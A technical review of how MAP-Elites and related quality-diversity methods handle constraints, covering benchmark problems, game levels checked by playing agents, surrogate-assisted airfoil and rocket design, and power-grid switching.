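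A second algorithm, ECHT-DE, which combines four constraint-handling techniques, fell short of 100% only on C11 and C12. *Differential evolution with ensemble of constraint handling techniques* (Mallipeddi and Suganthan, 2010) argues that no single technique can be the best on every problem.

### Why the search fell behind

Fioravanzo and Iacca suggest that their search lacks a bias towards feasibility, based on work by Thomas Runarsson and Xin Yao on multi-objective methods, which treat each violation as an extra quantity to minimize. *Evolutionary search and constraint violations* (2003) compared that approach with an ordinary penalty on several benchmark problems and found it neither efficient nor effective in practice.

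The archive has the same weakness because parents come from all filled cells with equal probability. With three inequality constraints and a full grid, the feasible cell supplies one parent in 125, or about 1,600 of the 198,000 parents chosen in a 10-variable run. Selection within a cell also ignores violation, so in the top bin, a solution with a violation of 1,000,000 beats one with a violation of 2 if its objective value is slightly better.

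This could explain why so many runs found no feasible solution, but it is a weaker explanation for the poor quality of the feasible solutions that were found. C7 has one constraint and therefore five cells, so the feasible cell supplied at least a fifth of all parents. Lower objective values are better, and εDEag reached zero. The median run of MAP-Elites ended at about 7 billion with small mutations alone, and at about 317,000 with crossover added.

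Mutation size had an even larger effect on C14, where each variable ranges from −1,000 to 1,000. The small mutations had a standard deviation of 0.1, apparently in the same units, so the search could hardly move. Its median result was 1.3 × 10¹⁵, roughly what a random point would score. Raising the standard deviation to 0.5 reduced the median to 8.4 × 10⁸ with no change to the archive. But on C2, the larger mutations found feasible solutions less often.

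Fioravanzo and Iacca did not run the same mutations with a different archive or with Deb's rules, so their results can't separate the effect of violation axes from that of crude mutations. The results do show that a designer should be careful about relying on the objective values in such a map, since the feasible corner may hold a very poor solution.

MAP-Elites apparently beat εDEag on the 10-variable version of C1, one of the five problems MAP-Elites always solved, but the result is doubtful. Its best run with crossover reached −0.83, against −0.747 for εDEag. However, εDEag's 25 runs averaged −0.747 with very little variation, which suggests that they had reached the optimum, while MAP-Elites averaged −0.57. The two projects may have coded the problem slightly differently.

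Meeting some of the benchmark's constraints also worsens the score considerably. On C13, the top-ranked result with crossover scored −447 while breaking two of the three constraints, whereas εDEag's best feasible solution scored about −68. These scores don't show which constraint accounts for the difference. A map could, but Fioravanzo and Iacca print maps only for C1, C2 and C16, and they don't calculate how much any particular constraint worsens the score. They support the maps' usefulness with argument and these pictures, but don't test whether designers make better decisions with the maps.

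### Later work

Fioravanzo and Iacca's later book chapter, *MAP-Elites for Constrained Optimization*, repeats the method and the MAP-Elites results and adds εDEag's scores for comparison. It still only proposes improvements, including the ε-constraint method and a local search within each cell, and no later study seems to have tested them on an archive with violation axes.

Most work on constrained archives does not use violations as axes. Sfikas and colleagues noted in 2023 that many methods take their constraint handling from FI-2Pop. *A survey on Quality-Diversity optimization* (Qin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) still lists constrained problems among the field's difficulties, especially when there are no well-defined descriptors. Violation axes could help in those cases, because any problem with measurable constraints already has them.

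Using the limited quantity itself as the axis is a related idea with stronger theoretical support. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) studies the problem of choosing k items out of n, such as places for k sensors, to maximize a value that never falls when an item is added. The archive has one cell for each possible number of items, from 0 to n, so it distinguishes between solutions below the limit as well as above it.

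The paper proves that MAP-Elites can be expected to find a set of k items worth at least

(1 − e^(−γ)) × the optimum

in a bounded time. Here γ measures how closely the value follows the rule of diminishing returns, under which an item adds less to a large set than to a small one. When the rule holds exactly, γ is 1 and the guarantee is about 63% of the optimum. The proof follows a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the most useful item. The best set of three sensors stays in its cell until a mutation adds a good fourth, and the new set then competes only with other sets of four.

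The same change would help with the bracket. If weight were the axis, with a boundary at 2 kg, the archive could keep both light and heavy feasible brackets and still show what extra weight gains. The proof does not cover the bracket, because it depends on the problem being a choice of items from a set. It also does not cover the CEC problems, where the variables are continuous and a mutation may not lead to a neighbouring cell.

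### Constraints that nobody wrote

A violation map can show how much performance is lost to a constraint only if that constraint has an axis. The design with the 20-metre lens would have had zero violation on every axis, so it would have been placed in the feasible corner. An axis for thickness could have shown how much performance the designer would lose at each thickness limit, but someone would first have had to think of including it.

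Violation axes can make an unforeseen exploit more damaging. Sorting Sims's creatures by body height kept two of the three walkers in the archive. If the only axis is instead the violation of a body weight limit, and all the creatures are within the limit, they compete for one cell and the tall faller displaces all three walkers.

The trade-offs shown on the map would then be misleading too. Heavier creatures that fall could fill the infeasible cells, and the designer would learn only how much further a creature can fall if it is allowed to weigh more. Such a map can look reasonable, with distance rising steadily as the weight limit loosens. The designer would have to watch the creatures move to notice the problem.

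## Game levels: constraints checked by a playing agent

In many games, the only practical way to find out whether a level is winnable is to play it, so designers have a game-playing agent try it. A win proves that the level is winnable, but the agent may also lose levels that a better player could win.

This asymmetry matters most when a level has to teach something. A *Super Mario Bros.* level that teaches running should be winnable, but nobody should be able to win it without running. An agent that misses a winning route affects these two constraints in opposite ways:

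| Constraint | What would prove it | Effect of a missed route |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can win the level | one winning run | the checker may reject a good level |
| Nobody can win it without running | the failure of every possible run without running | the checker may accept a bad level |

Smith, Butler and Popović (2013), in *Quantifying over Play*, combine both constraints in one formula. They look for a puzzle p and a solution s such that, for every possible attempt t,

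Solves(s, p) and [Solves(t, p) ⇒ Concept(t, p)]

The first part needs a single example, while the second requires every successful attempt to use the concept the puzzle teaches.

People also miss routes to a solution. Smith and colleagues work on *Refraction*, a game in which players split and combine laser beams to make fractions. One level was meant to make players add 1/12 and 1/12. Its designer included two beams of 1/6 to catch players who believe that 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/12. But 1/6 equals 2/12, so a player could use one of those beams and skip the addition. The team noticed this only much later.

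An agent's win proves that a level can be won only if the agent plays by the game's real rules. *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (2026) describes a checker for *Lode Runner* that searches for a path to each piece of gold but leaves out digging and enemy movement. Only 22.67% of the original game's levels pass. The checker also ignores deadlocks and the order in which the player collects the gold, so it could pass an unwinnable level.

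### Three ways to require a mechanic

A mechanic is an event that a game's rules allow, such as a high jump or collecting a coin. *Intentional Computational Level Design*, by Khalifa and three co-authors, describes three ways to generate *Super Mario Bros.* scenes around chosen mechanics. A scene is one screen, built from 14 vertical slices of the original levels, with three slices of plain floor at each end. Among feasible scenes, simpler ones have higher fitness, and simplicity mainly means fewer changes of tile from left to right.

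All three methods check levels with an agent by Robin Baumgarten that won the first Mario AI competition in 2009. It uses A* search to look ahead for the fastest route to the right-hand edge. The team calls it the "perfect agent" but acknowledges it makes mistakes.

- **Limited agents.** The full agent and a handicapped copy both play the scene. The full agent must win and the copy must lose. One copy cannot run, another cannot hold the jump button for long, and a third cannot see enemies.
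- **Punishing model.** The full agent plays with two different simulators for looking ahead. One is accurate. The other predicts that Mario will die if he uses the chosen mechanic, so the agent tries to avoid it. The team tested six mechanics: high jumps, speed, stomping on enemies, killing them with a shell, mushrooms and coins.
- **Mechanics as descriptors.** The full agent plays the scene and must win. Eight yes-or-no descriptors record which mechanics occurred during the run, which gives 2⁸ = 256 cells.

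Only the method with descriptors uses constrained MAP-Elites. Each cell holds one feasible scene and up to 20 infeasible ones. The other two methods use FI-2Pop to search for a single scene.

For limited agents, the constraint score is 1 if the full agent wins and the limited agent loses. Otherwise it is

(d_full − d_limited) / d_scene

where d_full and d_limited are the distances that the two agents travel and d_scene is the length of the scene. If the full agent crosses 75% of a scene and the limited agent 25%, the score is 0.5. If both win, it is 0. The punishing model uses the same formula, with the punished run in place of the limited agent's. With descriptors, the score is 1 for a win and otherwise the share of the scene that the agent crosses.

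The formula gives the search some guidance while the full agent is still losing. Once both agents can win, however, if the limited agent dies by accident anywhere in the scene, the score jumps from 0 to 1 and a scene that doesn't require the mechanic counts as feasible.

The team ran each configuration five times, for 1,000 generations of 100 new scenes. Team members then played the resulting scenes themselves.

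### Scenes that passed by mistake

The best scene for the agent that cannot run did not require running. It contained a koopa paratroopa, a winged turtle that kills Mario if it lands on him. The limited agent set off at once and died when the turtle came down. A player could survive without running by waiting for the turtle to land before walking on, or by jumping on it.

The other two limited agents did better. The scene for the agent that cannot see enemies required the player to jump over or stomp on a turtle. The scene for the agent with short jumps had a gap that required both a long press of the jump button and a run-up, so it did not isolate the high jump.

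With the punishing model, the team judged that four of the six scenes were impossible to win without the chosen mechanic, and that a creative player could avoid it in the other two, the scenes for shell kills and mushrooms. The judgements of impossibility have the same weakness as the agent's, because they depend on team members not finding another route.

The best fitness in the mushroom search fluctuated throughout between zero, when no scene met the constraint, and more than 0.8. In one generation the agent would fail to find a route without the mushroom, and in the next it would find one, which moved the scene back to the infeasible population. The search spent most of its generations replacing these scenes and had few left to simplify them.

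The archive contained scenes with between zero and all eight of the mechanics. One scene with all eight included two enemies and a block containing a mushroom, but a player could cross it along the top of the blocks without touching an enemy. The scene still satisfied the constraint, which required only that the agent win. The cell's label describes what happened in one run, not what the scene requires.

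A "no" in the label is equally weak evidence, because a level can contain mechanics that the agent doesn't trigger. *Mech-Elites* (Charity, Green and colleagues, 2020) used constrained MAP-Elites with mechanics as descriptors for four simpler games. In one level based on *The Legend of Zelda*, the agent only picked up the key and reached the door. It happened not to bump into any of the level's monsters or walls.

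### Repeated plays and stronger agents

The Mario team tried to limit false passes by keeping each scene's lowest constraint score over repeated plays. If the limited agent wins even once, the score falls to 0 or below and stays there.

Repeating the play ten times works well against occasional mistakes. If the limited agent misses an available route half the time, the scene has about a one in 1,000 chance of passing all ten plays. But if the agent misses the route 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%. The surviving scenes therefore exploit the agent's most consistent mistakes.

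Keeping the lowest score can also reject good scenes. Suppose a scene requires running. The limited agent always stops at 60%, while the full agent wins twice and dies once at 90%. The lowest score is 0.3, so the full agent's one death makes the scene infeasible.

For future work, the team proposes running the same agent several times and using its best run, which suits the test better. The full agent's best run is a win, which proves that the scene is winnable. The limited agent's best run is still a loss, so it found no winning shortcut in any of its runs. But ten plays per agent would take ten times as much computation, and a single search already generates 100,000 scenes.

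The other proposal is to use a stronger agent, which could help with consistent mistakes. Schäfer (2025), in *Comparing an A-Star and a Monte Carlo Tree Search based Agent*, reimplemented Baumgarten's agent and found that it struggles with obstacles that force it to replan. *Optimizing Super Mario game tree search* (2023) presents a faster agent that should beat every standard level, and a prototype that can solve mazes, which no earlier agent could. A search that used an earlier agent as its checker could wrongly classify a maze as a level that nobody can win without the chosen mechanic.

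An agent that tried every possible sequence of actions would remove the problem. The Mario team considered recording a mechanic only if it occurs in every possible solution, but concluded that this was impractical even for *Super Mario Bros.* Schäfer counts 12 useful button combinations, and the game accepts a new one every 40 milliseconds. One second of play therefore allows 12²⁵ (about 10²⁷) sequences, although many lead to the same position.

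Theory suggests that no shortcut will work for every level. *Classic Nintendo Games are (Computationally) Hard* (2012) proves that deciding whether Mario can reach the goal is NP-hard when levels can be arbitrarily large, so no known method is fast in every case. *You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels* (Demaine, Hall and colleagues, 2024) proves that for several later Mario games the question is undecidable if the number of enemies is unlimited and the timer is extremely long or absent. Trying every sequence of inputs would eventually find a win if there is one, but no procedure can identify every unwinnable level. A single screen with a normal time limit is finite, so the obstacle there is the amount of computation required.

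Exact checks are feasible for some puzzle games. *Representing and Generating Levels Over Time through Playtrace Reconstructive Partitioning* (2026) tests box-pushing puzzles with a solver that visits every position the player can reach.

Smith and colleagues generated *Refraction* puzzles with no shortcuts, meaning solutions that avoid a required concept. One half of their solver proposes a puzzle with a solution, and the other half searches for a shortcut. Each shortcut it finds becomes a new constraint on later proposals. On a 10 × 10 board with about 40 pieces, the solver took 7 seconds to find a puzzle that always needs both a splitter and a combiner. It took 152 seconds for the hardest request, a puzzle in which every solution connects all the pieces in one network.

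At those speeds, a search that generates 100,000 levels would take more than a week. But an archive search would need only the second half of the solver, because the search itself generates the puzzles. The method also suits *Refraction* because its puzzles don't depend on reflexes or timing.

### Levels that people cannot win

A correct checker can still accept levels that are no use to people. *Generating Levels That Teach Mechanics* (Green, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by much of the same team, used the full and limited agents to make tutorial scenes. A scene was feasible as long as its green pipes were complete, and its fitness was the difference between the distances the two agents travelled. Within about 15 generations, each search found a scene that the full agent finished but the limited agent got only a fifth of the way through.

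The scene for running began with a very high wall. To climb it, the player had to run at the wall and jump off it at exactly the right point. The player then had to make a running jump across a gap, and anyone who fell had to climb the wall again. The agent could do this, but Green and colleagues doubted that a beginner could.

The scene for enemies also failed, because all three enemies walked off a ledge at the start, so a player who did not move right immediately would never meet them. The limited agent reacted fast enough to reach them and die. Green and colleagues write that a player, human or AI, would need the chosen mechanic to win each scene, but a person who waited a moment would not need it here.

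They suggest using more human-like agents. Talakat's agents, which repeat actions at random to imitate limited dexterity, were a simple attempt at this. Charity and colleagues added an even simpler test, in which an agent that does nothing must survive for 70 time steps in at least three of five trials. This gives people time to react at the start, but doesn't test whether they can finish the level.

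Learning by trial and error does not necessarily make an agent play more like a person. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained Mario agents on up to 50,000 generated levels. Their best agent won 85.5% of 1,000 new levels, given ten attempts at each. But across all three playing styles they trained, the agents' preferred action matched a human player's only 1.5% of the time. Further training on recordings of people raised the match rate to 32.4%. Agents trained only on the recordings reached 39.7% but did not play as well. Arimura and colleagues caution that exact matching gives no credit for other actions a person might plausibly have taken.

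A human-like agent would also suit only one of the two constraints. It is good for testing whether a person can win, because an agent with superhuman reflexes can win levels that are too hard for people. The strongest available agent is safer for testing whether anyone can win without running, because a weaker one misses more routes. A designer could therefore use a human-like full agent and a very strong limited agent, although nobody seems to have tested this combination. The human-like agent may be difficult to build for a new game because, as *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) points out, developers may not yet know how people will play it.

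Human testers remove the need for an agent that imitates people, but a human's failure, like an agent's, does not prove that a level is unplayable. In *Game2Player* (2026), reviewers checked 287 game tasks and found no errors in the games or their scoring, yet first-time players succeeded at only 51.8% of them. A designer who rejected every level that one tester failed would discard many playable ones.

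The organizers of ARC-AGI-3, a set of games for testing AI systems, used a looser rule. According to *VISTA* (2026), they gave each game to ten people who had never seen it and kept the game if at least two of them completed every level. Their study took 486 participants. A designer couldn't test 100,000 scenes this way but could test the 256 or fewer elites in a finished archive.

It is still unclear how often agents accept generated levels that people cannot win. Green and colleagues relied on one team member's play, and no recent study seems to have measured this rate.

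Some levels that pass are unwinnable for agents and people alike. Charity and colleagues wanted tutorial levels that last about 70 time steps, so their playability score for a level is

- 1 / (|T − 70| + 1) if the agent wins at step T
- 0.25 / (|T − 70| + 1) if the agent loses at step T

Charity and colleagues count a level that passes the idle test as feasible if the playing agent's score on it reaches 0.1. An agent that loses at step 70 scores 0.25, so the level passes. In *Plants*, a game about defending against zombies, the archive kept a level where the zombies start so close that they always win. The researchers think the search had placed the zombies so that the agent would survive for almost exactly the ideal time.

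The score suits *Plants* particularly badly, because a player wins by surviving for 1,000 ticks. If a tick is the same as a time step, a win scores about 0.001, far less than a well-timed loss, even though the partial credit was supposed to guide the search towards winnable levels.

### Levels that anyone can win

A weak agent can also fill the archive with trivial levels. *RealPortals*, another of the four games, normally requires players to cross water by creating portals. The agent cannot solve the game's normal levels, so the search could satisfy the constraint only with much easier ones. The resulting levels tended to have no water, and only 8% of the elites involved stepping into a portal. A player could win the elite that triggered the most mechanics, 16 of 35, by taking two steps to the right.

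*RealPortals* produced 231 elites and no other game produced more than 25, but neither the number of elites nor the labels showed that the archive contained trivial levels. A stronger agent would have allowed harder levels into the archive but would not have excluded the trivial ones, because they are winnable. Excluding them would require another constraint, such as a minimum solution length.

Another option is to check whether better players do better. Nasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mortar*, use MAP-Elites to evolve game mechanics, and test each one in complete games played by five agents. Three agents search ahead to different extents, one acts at random and one does nothing. With five agents there are ten pairs, and the game's score is

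τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / 10

If every agent wins, every pair is tied and the score is 0, so a trivial game scores poorly. In *AllyCraft*, only the random and idle agents swapped places, so nine of the ten pairs were in the expected order and the score was (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

Ten people then compared three pairs of the generated games. The total below is the number of votes for interesting, novel, fun and easy to understand, minus the number of votes for frustrating.

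| Games compared | Agent scores (τ) | Human totals |
|---|---|---|
| *HuntBreakout* and *TreasureHunt* | 0.5 and 0.4 | 22 and 3 |
| *AllyCraft* and *CrystalCavernsCommander* | 0.8 and 0.3 | 17 and 6 |
| *MagneticProwess* and *HeroHunt* | 0.6 and 0.3 | 10 and 16 |

People agreed with the agents on two pairs and disagreed on the third. Random guesses would agree with the agents on at least two of the three pairs half the time, so this is little evidence that the score predicts what people enjoy. Nasir and colleagues asked people only which games they preferred, not whether they could win them.

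## Engineering design: constraints that are predicted or approximated

Engineers often have a checker that is more reliable than a game-playing agent, but it is too slow to run on every design. A detailed simulation of the airflow around a wing can take hours. One MAP-Elites search for the gaits of a six-legged robot needed 20 million evaluations, which would take one computer about 2,300 years if each took an hour.

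The search therefore needs a faster substitute, such as a surrogate (a learned model that predicts the simulator's result) or a simplified version of the physics. Both give wrong results for some designs, and an infeasible design wrongly accepted as feasible can take a feasible design's place in a cell.

### Predicting whether a wing has enough lift

*Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2017) introduced a method called SAIL and tested it on airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. The goal was low drag, and each airfoil had to have the same area as an existing design, the RAE2822, and produce at least as much lift. The descriptors were the height of the airfoil's highest point and its position along the wing, each divided into 25 intervals.

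SAIL uses Gaussian processes as its surrogates. A Gaussian process predicts a value for a new design and also gives a standard deviation for that prediction, which is small near designs that the simulator has already evaluated. The search works like this:

1. Simulate 50 airfoils spread evenly over the design space.
2. Train one model of drag and one of lift on all the results so far.
3. Run MAP-Elites with the models in place of the simulator, favouring airfoils with low predicted drag or an uncertain prediction.
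4. Simulate ten of the resulting elites, from cells spread evenly over the archive. Go back to step 2 until 1,000 simulations have been used.
5. Run MAP-Elites once more on the models' best estimates to produce the final map.

When the simulator evaluates an airfoil, its fitness is

−log(C_D) × lift factor × area factor

where C_D is the drag coefficient. The lift factor is 1 if the lift reaches the required level, and otherwise the square of the lift divided by that level. The area factor is (1 − e)⁷, where e is the relative error in area.

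The penalties multiply the score, so their strength is set by exponents instead of weights. An airfoil with 1% too little area keeps 93% of its score. Because the score uses the logarithm of drag, an airfoil with a starting drag coefficient of 0.01 would need about 29% less drag to make up for that loss. A 1% shortfall in lift would take only about 9% less drag to offset. The area requirement is therefore close to a strict equality, while the lift requirement leaves more room to trade lift for lower drag.

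The program can calculate area directly from the shape, so that constraint is exact throughout. Lift has to be predicted. During the search, SAIL replaces the lift factor with the probability that the airfoil has enough lift, which changes the constraint considerably. Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 2% of the required lift:

| Predicted lift | Lift factor if the prediction is exactly right | Factor used in the search |
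|---|---|---|
| 4% above the requirement | 1 | 0.98 |
| equal to the requirement | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4% below the requirement | 0.92 | 0.02 |

An airfoil predicted to exactly meet the requirement loses half its score, so the search favours designs with a safety margin. The margin shrinks as the model becomes more certain. In contrast, SAIL rewards uncertainty about drag by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the score, because an uncertain design might be very good and simulating it will improve the model.

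Gaier and colleagues tested the predictions by simulating every airfoil in the final map. More than 90% of the drag predictions and more than 80% of the lift predictions were within 5% of the simulated value. Up to a fifth of the airfoils therefore had a lift error above 5%, and an error that large can make an airfoil fail the lift constraint when it was predicted to pass, unless the predicted margin is large. The paper reports the accuracy of the predictions but not the share of airfoils that had enough lift.

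The largest drag errors were in a part of the map where the flow simulator often failed to produce a valid result. SAIL can skip an invalid design and simulate the next one, so it may have collected little training data there.

Elsewhere the map was good. In nearly half of the 577 cells that Gaier and colleagues considered, the airfoil was within 5% of the best known score. They found those best scores by running CMA-ES, a standard optimizer, 20 times in each cell, which took about 11.5 million simulations in total. SAIL used 1,000 simulations, and MAP-Elites without a surrogate did worse than SAIL even with 100,000.

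Gaier and colleagues also tested whether training the model on designs picked by the search makes it more accurate. They measured how well different models predicted the drag of the best airfoils from CMA-ES. A model trained on the airfoils SAIL picked had about a tenth of the mean squared error of one trained on the same number of airfoils spread evenly over the design space. If the model overestimates the performance of a kind of airfoil, the search will tend to pick that kind, and the simulation will reveal the error. The test covered only drag, but the same process should also correct errors in predicted lift.

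The same three researchers later applied SAIL to three-dimensional shapes with an accurate flow simulation, in *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2018).

### Expected violation

Unlike SAIL, which puts its constraints into the score, Brevault and Balesdent keep the two separate in *Bayesian Quality-Diversity approaches for constrained optimization problems with mixed variables*. Their method is for the early design of rockets and aircraft, when engineers have not yet settled every specification. For a rocket, the payload and target orbit may still be undecided, so these become the descriptors. The archive then shows the cheapest rocket for each combination. The constraints cover requirements such as the thrust-to-weight ratio.

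The method trains a separate Gaussian process for the objective, each descriptor and each constraint. To choose what to simulate next, it looks in every cell for the design that minimizes

f̂(x) − kσ̂(x), subject to EV_i(x) ≤ t_i for every constraint i

Here f̂ is the predicted cost, σ̂ is its standard deviation, and k sets how strongly the search favours uncertain designs. EV_i is the expected violation of constraint i, and t_i is the largest value that the engineer will accept. If the model predicts a value ĝ for the constraint, with standard deviation s, then

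EV = ĝ Φ(ĝ/s) + s φ(ĝ/s)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. This is the average of max(0, g) over all the values that the model considers possible.

Take the bracket with a weight limit of 2 kg, and suppose a surrogate predicts the weight of four designs:

| Design | Predicted weight | Standard deviation | Chance of meeting the limit | Expected violation |
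|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.90 kg | 0.01 kg | almost 100% | almost 0 |
| B | 1.90 kg | 0.10 kg | 84% | 0.008 kg |
| C | 1.90 kg | 0.30 kg | 63% | 0.076 kg |
| D | 2.05 kg | 0.01 kg | almost 0% | 0.050 kg |

With a tolerance of 0.01 kg, designs A and B qualify for simulation. Expected violation and the probability that SAIL uses rank C and D differently. D almost certainly breaks the limit, but by only 50 grams, so its expected violation is smaller than C's. SAIL's factor would strongly favour C. Probability is the better guide if the limit is absolute, but expected violation is better if the engineer may still negotiate the limit, as in early design.

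MAP-Elites searches all the cells at once, using the models' predictions. It compares designs by Deb's rules, so a design that meets the tolerances beats one that does not. The simulator then evaluates the chosen designs, and their true values determine whether and where they enter the final archive. A design intended for one cell can end up in another if its predicted payload or altitude was wrong.

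SAIL's final map contains many airfoils that no simulator has evaluated. This lets SAIL fill hundreds of cells with little computation, but the engineer still has to check each airfoil before relying on it. An archive that accepts only simulated designs cannot have more filled cells than the number of simulations run.

Rocket designs also include choices that are not numbers, such as the type of propellant. A Gaussian process requires a measure of how similar two designs are, so Brevault and Balesdent multiply the similarity of the numerical variables by the similarity of the choices. They tried a simpler version that treats any two different propellants as equally similar, and another that learns a separate similarity for each pair. In both versions, results for one propellant can improve predictions for another.

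They tested the method on three mathematical problems and two from aerospace, with ten runs each. On one mathematical problem, it converged better than MAP-Elites with 160 exact evaluations. One aerospace problem was to design sounding rockets, which carry instruments to high altitude without entering orbit. The method had 300 evaluations to find the cheapest rocket for different payloads and peak altitudes. MAP-Elites needs many evaluations before it makes much progress, so beating it on such small budgets is a modest test. A comparison with SAIL-style penalties would reveal more about the constraint handling.

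Brevault and Balesdent list SAIL among earlier methods that do not handle constraints. Strictly, SAIL does handle them, but only through its score.

### When the design determines the constraints

Some design choices change which constraints apply. A two-stage rocket has variables and constraints that a single-stage rocket lacks. Baraton, Urbano and colleagues (2023) call these conditional search-space problems.

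Baraton's 2025 thesis, *Optimisation qualité-diversité pour problème à ensembles de définition conditionnels*, extends quality-diversity search to problems with conditional domains. An adapted version of an ordinary quality-diversity algorithm converged faster than separate searches for each configuration, but it needed too many evaluations to be used with slow simulators. Baraton therefore developed two Bayesian methods that work with a limited number of evaluations.

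In the thesis, Baraton also stores several solutions in each cell. A two-stage and a three-stage rocket may carry the same payload to the same orbit at almost the same cost, and ordinary MAP-Elites would keep only the cheaper one. Keeping both could also help with uncertain constraints, because the engineer has an alternative if one rocket later fails a more accurate check.

Conditional constraints make violations harder to compare. If Deb's third rule uses the total violation, a three-stage rocket can rank below a single-stage one just because more constraints apply to it. Averaging over the constraints that apply would reduce this bias, but a rocket that meets most of its requirements could then have a low average despite a serious violation.

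### Rearranging a power grid

Power grids have a well-known simplified model, so a search can use that instead of learning one. Grid operators must keep lines from carrying more power than they can safely handle. When the electricity market's schedule would overload some lines, the operator usually pays power stations to change their output, which is known as redispatch. Managing congestion cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024. Operators can also redirect power away from the busy lines at almost no cost by opening and closing switches to rearrange the grid.

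Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, present ToOp, a tool that uses MAP-Elites to find such rearrangements. Two European grid operators are evaluating it. Its three descriptors measure how far an arrangement departs from the normal grid:

- the number of lines or transformers disconnected, from 0 to 2
- the number of substations split into two electrically separate parts, from 0 to 3
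- the number of connections moved within substations, from 0 to 45

This gives 3 × 4 × 46 = 552 cells. An operator can then decide whether reducing overload further is worth the risk that each extra switch adds.

ToOp handles different constraints in different ways. Before the search starts, it removes any single action that would cut off part of the grid, either in normal operation or after a failure. The mutations also never split the same substation twice. Line limits go into the fitness:

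F = −(overload + 200 × lines overloaded in normal operation + 50 × lines overloaded after a failure)

ToOp measures the overload in megawatts by taking each line's worst case over a list of possible failures and adding up the excess over all lines. For one of the two operators, it also subtracts any increase in overload caused by failures of busbars, the conductors that join lines inside a substation.

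An arrangement that breaks line limits can therefore still be an elite. Westerbeck and colleagues accept this because the operator can remove the remaining overload by redispatch. ToOp does not check short circuits or dynamic stability (whether the grid recovers from a disturbance) and leaves those checks to the operator.

The search calculates power flows with the DC model, a linear approximation that ignores losses and voltage changes. The more accurate AC model is orders of magnitude slower. Using the DC model on a graphics processor, ToOp evaluated 768,064 arrangements of one grid and 512,128 of the other in three minutes. A separate program then checks selected arrangements with the AC model. To save time, it first tests the 20 failures that looked worst under the DC model and rejects an arrangement early if it does badly on them.

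On the second grid, only 16.9% of the candidates passed the AC check. For many of the others, the AC calculation did not converge, possibly because the voltage would have collapsed. About a quarter of the candidates failed because the overload had not improved or more lines were overloaded than before. All of those had looked better than the normal grid under the DC model.

The arrangements that passed still reduced the overload substantially. The best one cut the second grid's overload from 2,637 MW to 905 MW by splitting two substations and disconnecting two lines or transformers. Another reached 918 MW with the disconnections alone, and Westerbeck and colleagues expect that an operator would prefer it because it is simpler. On the first grid, the overload fell from 1,269 MW to 160 MW. No arrangement with only one change passed there, because changes that help in combination can do harm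 on their own.

Because of the descriptors, the arrangements that passed the AC check still had some variety. On the second grid, 133 passed, including at least one for every combination of splits and disconnections except the unchanged grid. But the check does not affect the archive, so an arrangement that fails it can keep its cell and go on producing offspring, while one that would have passed may already have lost its cell to an arrangement with a better DC score. Westerbeck and colleagues suggest feeding the AC results back into the search, which would make ToOp more like SAIL.

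### Four models for the same search

In *Which Model Belongs in the Loop?*, Bannmüller, Arowolo and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of model matters. They ran ToOp's version of MAP-Elites with four fitness functions, each pairing one of two kinds of physics with one of two kinds of calculation.

The evaluation uses either DC or AC physics, and either power flow or optimal power flow. A power-flow calculation keeps the market's schedule for the power stations fixed and calculates how much power each line would carry. The fitness is then the negative of the total overload, as in ToOp. Optimal power flow searches for the cheapest schedule that respects all the limits, so it includes the redispatch. The fitness is then the negative of that schedule's cost, divided by the cost for the unchanged grid.

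AC optimal power flow served as the reference, and Bannmüller and colleagues used it to judge the results of all four searches. They measured each arrangement z by

ΔC(z) = (C(z) − C(z₀)) / C(z₀)

where C is the cost according to the reference model and z₀ is the unchanged grid. A negative value is a saving.

An arrangement gets a fitness of −10⁹ if it splits the grid into disconnected parts or if the model finds no solution for it. This is far below any real score, so a solvable arrangement always replaces a penalized one in the same cell. As with any penalty in MAP-Elites, a penalized arrangement can still enter an empty cell.

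The archive had 225 cells, one for each combination of zero to four split substations and 45 switching distances, and each run lasted 1,000 generations. The main experiments used a standard test grid with 118 buses, which are the points where lines, power stations and consumers connect. Bannmüller and colleagues created 50 congested operating points, each with a different pattern of demand, and ran four random seeds on each, for a total of 200 runs per fitness function. They also tested a 793-bus grid at one operating point.

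| Fitness function | Schedule | Best-scoring elite on the 118-bus grid | Elites that the reference model could not solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC power flow | fixed | often raised the cost | some |
| AC power flow | fixed | the unchanged grid in 199 of 200 runs | more than with either DC model |
| DC optimal power flow | optimized | generally lowered the cost | about as many as DC power flow |
| AC optimal power flow | optimized | generally lowered the cost | this is the reference model |

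Optimizing the schedule within the fitness function mattered more than switching from DC to AC physics. The two optimal-power-flow searches also found cheaper arrangements on the 793-bus grid.

### A mismatched objective and a misjudged constraint

The power-flow searches went wrong in two ways, which an invented example can separate. Suppose the market's schedule overloads the unchanged grid by 100 MW, and the search finds three other arrangements:

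| Arrangement | Overload under the market's schedule | Cost of removing each megawatt | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged grid | 100 MW | €8 | €800 |
| A | 20 MW | €50 | €1,000 |
| B | 60 MW | €5 | €300 |
| C | 10 MW | no schedule works | none |

A power-flow score ranks A above B because A has less overload. But removing A's remaining overload requires starting an expensive power station, so A costs more than leaving the grid alone. The overload is calculated correctly and A can be made feasible, but the objective is mismatched because the score measures overload and the operator wants to reduce cost.

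The constraint is misjudged when C is ranked by a power-flow score. C comes first because it has the least overload, but the operator cannot use it because no schedule can bring every line within its limit.

Optimizing the schedule fixes the mismatched objective, since the score then measures cost. It may not fix the misjudged constraint, because DC optimal power flow may find a schedule for C that works only in the simplified physics. This is consistent with the results on the 118-bus grid, where the two DC searches kept similar numbers of unsolvable elites despite their different objectives.

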